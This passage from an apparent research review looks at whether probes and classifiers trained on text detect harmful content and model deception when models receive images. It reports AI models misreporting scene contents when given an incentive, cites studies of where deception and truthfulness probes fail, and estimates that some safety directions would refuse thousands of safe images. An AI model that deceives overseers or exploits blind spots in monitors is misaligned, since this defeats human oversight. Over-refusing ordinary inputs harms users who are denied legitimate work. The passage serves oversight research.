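Saha and colleagues got better transfer by also rewarding the model for explaining how the image and text combine. For models trained on any collection except Facebook's Hateful Memes, macro-F1 on unfamiliar collections rose in all 27 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. For models trained on Hateful Memes, it fell in seven of nine comparisons, possibly because that collection's labels are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues' guard model did better on all three tests that combine modalities when it was trained on explanations, while a version trained only on labels did worse than the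 base model on two of them.

### Deception and truthfulness probes

No one appears to have published a test of whether a deception or truthfulness probe fitted on text works when a model receives images. This is a large gap, because deception is one of the main things overseers hope to detect from a model's internal representations.

Deception probes have also transferred, but only within text. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to separate honest from deceptive answers and moved them between model families, ways of prompting the lie, and languages. Because raw vectors can't be compared across families, the probes used relative codes. The probes still transferred between languages when the honest prompts were padded to the same length as the deceptive ones, which rules out prompt length as the explanation.

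Truthfulness probes can fail when the wording changes slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements was almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it misjudged nearly all negated statements, rating true ones as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A test on images would also have to cover many layers and include more than simple descriptions.

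The closest work on images, *Mirage Probes* (2026), studies a failure other than deception, in which a model's answers seem to describe a picture but don't depend on it. It labels such cases by comparing the model's answers with and without the image, then tests whether a probe can recover the labels from the model's internal representations. Such a probe could help an overseer catch unsupported answers, but a model can give an unsupported answer without being deceptive. The probe's training also involved images from the start, so it was not carried over from text.

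Images may also change how often models deceive. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) gave vision-language advisers an incentive to misreport what a scene contained. They complied 14 percentage points less often when they received the scene as an image than as text with the same information, and no model complied more often with images. A researcher who tests a deception probe on images should therefore check that the model is actually deceiving there, because a prompt that produces lies with text may not produce them with images.

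The survey *AI Deception* (2025) notes that multimodal models lack standard benchmarks for deception and calls for ways to monitor it. The phrase "multimodal deception detection" can be misleading, because it often refers to detecting deception by people rather than by models. *DecepGPT* (2026), for instance, trains on contestants lying on a television game show.

### What AI companies say they do

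OpenAI's published descriptions suggest that its monitors take images directly. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT Images 2.0, safety classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A multimodal model trained to reason about content policies then checks the input images and the finished picture. For version 2.5, OpenAI says that this monitor checks all text and image input, so it can in principle judge text and images that are harmful only in combination.

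OpenAI also offers developers a moderation model that accepts text and images, scores each category of harm and, where relevant, reports which type of input triggered the category (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). Coverage varies, and in the developer guide OpenAI tells users to check which categories apply to text, to images or to both. The model doesn't classify audio. Approved organisations can use a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) says its own classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

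Anthropic has described a production-grade system that combines linear probes with external classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the successor to classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system uses 40 times less computing power than a baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

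At that refusal rate, the text-derived directions are far from ready for ordinary use. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images are unsafe. At the rates D'Incà and colleagues measured, InternVL 3.5 would refuse about 70 of the unsafe images and 10,300 safe ones. Qwen3.5, the most selective model they tested, would refuse about 51 unsafe images and 600 safe ones.
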